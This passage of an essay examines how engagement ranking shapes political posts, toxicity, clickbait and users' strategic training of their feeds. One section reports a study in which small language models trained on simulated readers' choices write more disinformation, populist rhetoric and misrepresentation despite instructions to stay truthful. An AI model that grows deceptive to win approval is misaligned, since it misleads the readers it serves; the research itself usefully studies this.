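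The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?* (Ramaswamy and Bailey, 2026), which examined over 3.4 million tweets by candidates for the US Congress in 2020 and 2022. Candidates mostly wrote about the economy, health care and other subjects that voters considered important, even though tweets about divisive subjects such as guns, abortion and impeachment got much more engagement. Candidates who gained the most engagement from divisive subjects were no more likely than other candidates to raise them, partly because the gain in engagement shrinks as a candidate returns to the same subject. Ramaswamy and Bailey suggest that candidates also need to seem in step with their voters.

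This contradicts the simplest version of the selection argument, in which everyone drifts toward whatever gets the most attention. But the study is about topics, whereas the Polish party changed its tone, and a candidate can discuss a topic like health care angrily. Selection can also happen without anyone changing their behavior, if accounts that were already angry gain followers and the others give up.

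Ordinary users also contribute to the supply. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Stalinski used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from a random group of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube users for six weeks. Their own posts became less toxic. They also spent less time on these platforms and more on others that the extension didn't cover. So toxicity can spread from post to post, and a platform that removes it may lose some engagement, at least while its rivals don't remove it too.

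Theory suggests that creators' competition for engagement can also work against the platform. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who can attract engagement by improving a post or by using tricks such as clickbait. In the model, ranking by engagement encourages both and can leave users worse off than random recommendations would. It also produces less engagement than ranking by quality.

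Competition for clicks can reduce the total number of clicks. Suppose ten creators get 100 clicks each. A misleading headline gains its author 10 clicks but loses each of the other nine creators 2, because disappointed readers become warier. If all ten use such headlines, each gets 100 + 10 − 18 = 92 clicks, and the platform's total falls from 1,000 to 920. A creator who stops while the others continue gets only 82, so nobody stops.

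### Language models that compete for an audience

Human creators have habits and reputations that may keep them from chasing engagement. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied writers without these restraints by training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A model wrote competing versions of each message, and GPT-4o mini simulated 20 readers with different personalities, who commented on the versions and chose one. Training made the model more likely to write what the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

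El and Zou then used another model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages in which GPT-4o found each kind, before and after training with text feedback.

| Task | Harmful content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresentation | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Elections | Populist rhetoric | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Elections | Disinformation | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
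| Social media | Encouragement of unsafe behavior | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| Social media | Disinformation | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Readers preferred the trained Qwen's social media posts to the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons, but the trained model's rate of disinformation was nearly three times as high. Some of the falsehoods were small. For example, one post put the death toll of a bombing at 80, while the source article said at least 78.

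Llama is the exception, because its social media posts also became more popular but contained less disinformation, so winning an audience doesn't always require more disinformation. The results don't show why false details increased elsewhere. Readers may have preferred them, or they may have preferred a vivid style that produces more false details as a side effect. Researchers could test this by removing false messages before the readers vote and training again. If other harms still rose, the false details would not be their cause.

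Human readers confirmed part of the result, choosing the trained Llama's product descriptions over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). That check covered only sales, and readers' choices stood in for reach in place of an actual feed. Still, El and Zou show that a writer can become more misleading just by learning from an audience's choices, even when no one asks it to.

### Users who train their own feeds

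Users adapt to the ranking too. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) asked people to listen to songs in two five-minute sessions on a music player they had built. They told half of the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the others that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The player actually picked songs at random throughout. The analysis covered 657 people.

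Participants who had heard about likes rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who had heard about listening time. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more ratings than the others, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and listened to each song for less time. They seem to have given up some enjoyment during the session to try to steer the system toward better songs afterwards. A system that steers its users may also trade short-term results for later ones.

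Participants who expected recommendations also made more use of buttons that the instructions never mentioned, which suggests they weren't just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Nearly half of the participants said they did similar things on real platforms, and some ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many of the same kind. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports a survey of 100 TikTok users in which about 60% said they acted deliberately to influence their feeds. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) describes such behavior as likely to be rare, because most people can't or won't think that far ahead. It now looks fairly common, although people often act on guesses about how the algorithm works.

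Haupt and colleagues also show how this can make a platform's data misleading. Suppose someone gets 1 point of enjoyment from each woodworking video and 0.5 points from each popular comedy video. A new app shows them ten comedy videos. If they skip all ten, they lose 5 points. But if the app then replaces 20 of their next 100 comedy videos with woodworking, they gain 10. So they skip videos they would have liked, and their data look like those of someone who dislikes comedy. In the model, people exaggerate what sets them apart from others, and members of a minority may avoid mainstream videos altogether.

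This person's tastes haven't changed, but their record would make those tastes look narrower and easier to predict, which is how Russell expects a steered user to look. The platform in Haupt and colleagues' model also has exactly the same goals as its users. Predictable behavior can therefore be a sign that people are controlling their feeds or that the feeds are changing them.

Users who consider how their choices will affect later recommendations are harder to steer, since they can skip a post they would enjoy if they dislike what the feed might show them as a result. But this protects them only from changes they notice and object to. Someone whose tastes have slowly shifted will train the feed to serve their new tastes.

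Some users try to change other people's feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) reports a survey of 100 people, 32 of whom had done this. Readers on TikTok have organized to promote authors from marginalized groups whom they believe the algorithm suppresses. The paper shows mathematically how this can work. A system with limited data learns mainstream tastes first and recommends popular books to people who would prefer obscure ones. If enough mainstream readers respond to an obscure book, the system starts to recommend it to the people who want it. If they do this too much, the system wrongly classifies them as readers who prefer obscure books.

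The protest also benefits a platform that values engagement, because protesters engage more than they otherwise would. This follows almost directly from how the model measures the platform's success, but it is a realistic problem for anyone protesting against a feed by using it.

### Whether the whole arrangement has a goal

Facebook's managers wanted more interaction, political parties wanted votes, and readers wanted a feed worth reading. Could the platform, its creators and its users together still have been working toward angrier politics, even if none of them wanted it?

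It is easier to argue that engagement was a goal than that anger was. When engagement fell in 2017, Facebook changed its formula, publishers and parties changed their posts, and the decline in comments slowed. By Kenton and colleagues' criterion, this counts as evidence of a goal because the arrangement adapted to what brought engagement. According to Peretti, the posts that did well included racial provocation, junk science, disturbing news and gross images. These have little in common except the response they get, which is the kind of pattern Bennett looks for.

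Attempts to reduce engagement can also end up raising it, as with the protesters Fedorova and colleagues describe and the Chinese campaign to send people to bed. Luo and colleagues consider the campaign's effect unusually large for such a small change to the feed. They compare it with a Facebook experiment in which encouragement from peers raised posting by about 0.7%.

Much of this direction, however, came from Facebook's managers, who watched the numbers and chose the formula. When staff proposed to stop boosting posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, Zuckerberg said he wouldn't launch the change if it substantially reduced the interaction the company was measuring. Given the managers' goal, there is little need to attribute a further goal to the system as a whole.

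The remaining process is selection that nobody directs, as in the evolution of moths. Whether it counts as having a goal depends on the definition, and under Kenton and colleagues' definition it can. But the combined system is bad at increasing engagement. In the headline example, total clicks fall even though every creator acts sensibly. After the 2018 change, time spent on Facebook declined, as the company had predicted, and many users told its researchers that their feeds had got worse. The Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents, but "you use what works". These results are easier to explain as people responding to one another than as the pursuit of a common purpose.

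There is even less reason to think that the arrangement aims to change users. On this evidence, any lasting change in readers was a by-product, because publishers and parties would have the same reason to write angry posts, and Facebook the same reason to show them, if the posts still drew comments but left readers no angrier afterwards.

Some creators want to change what their readers believe or want. A party gains from converting people, and a commentator gains when the audience comes to want more of the same. X's ranked feed favored political activists, who aim to change minds. A system trained only on immediate responses can therefore spread deliberate persuasion without learning to persuade anyone itself.
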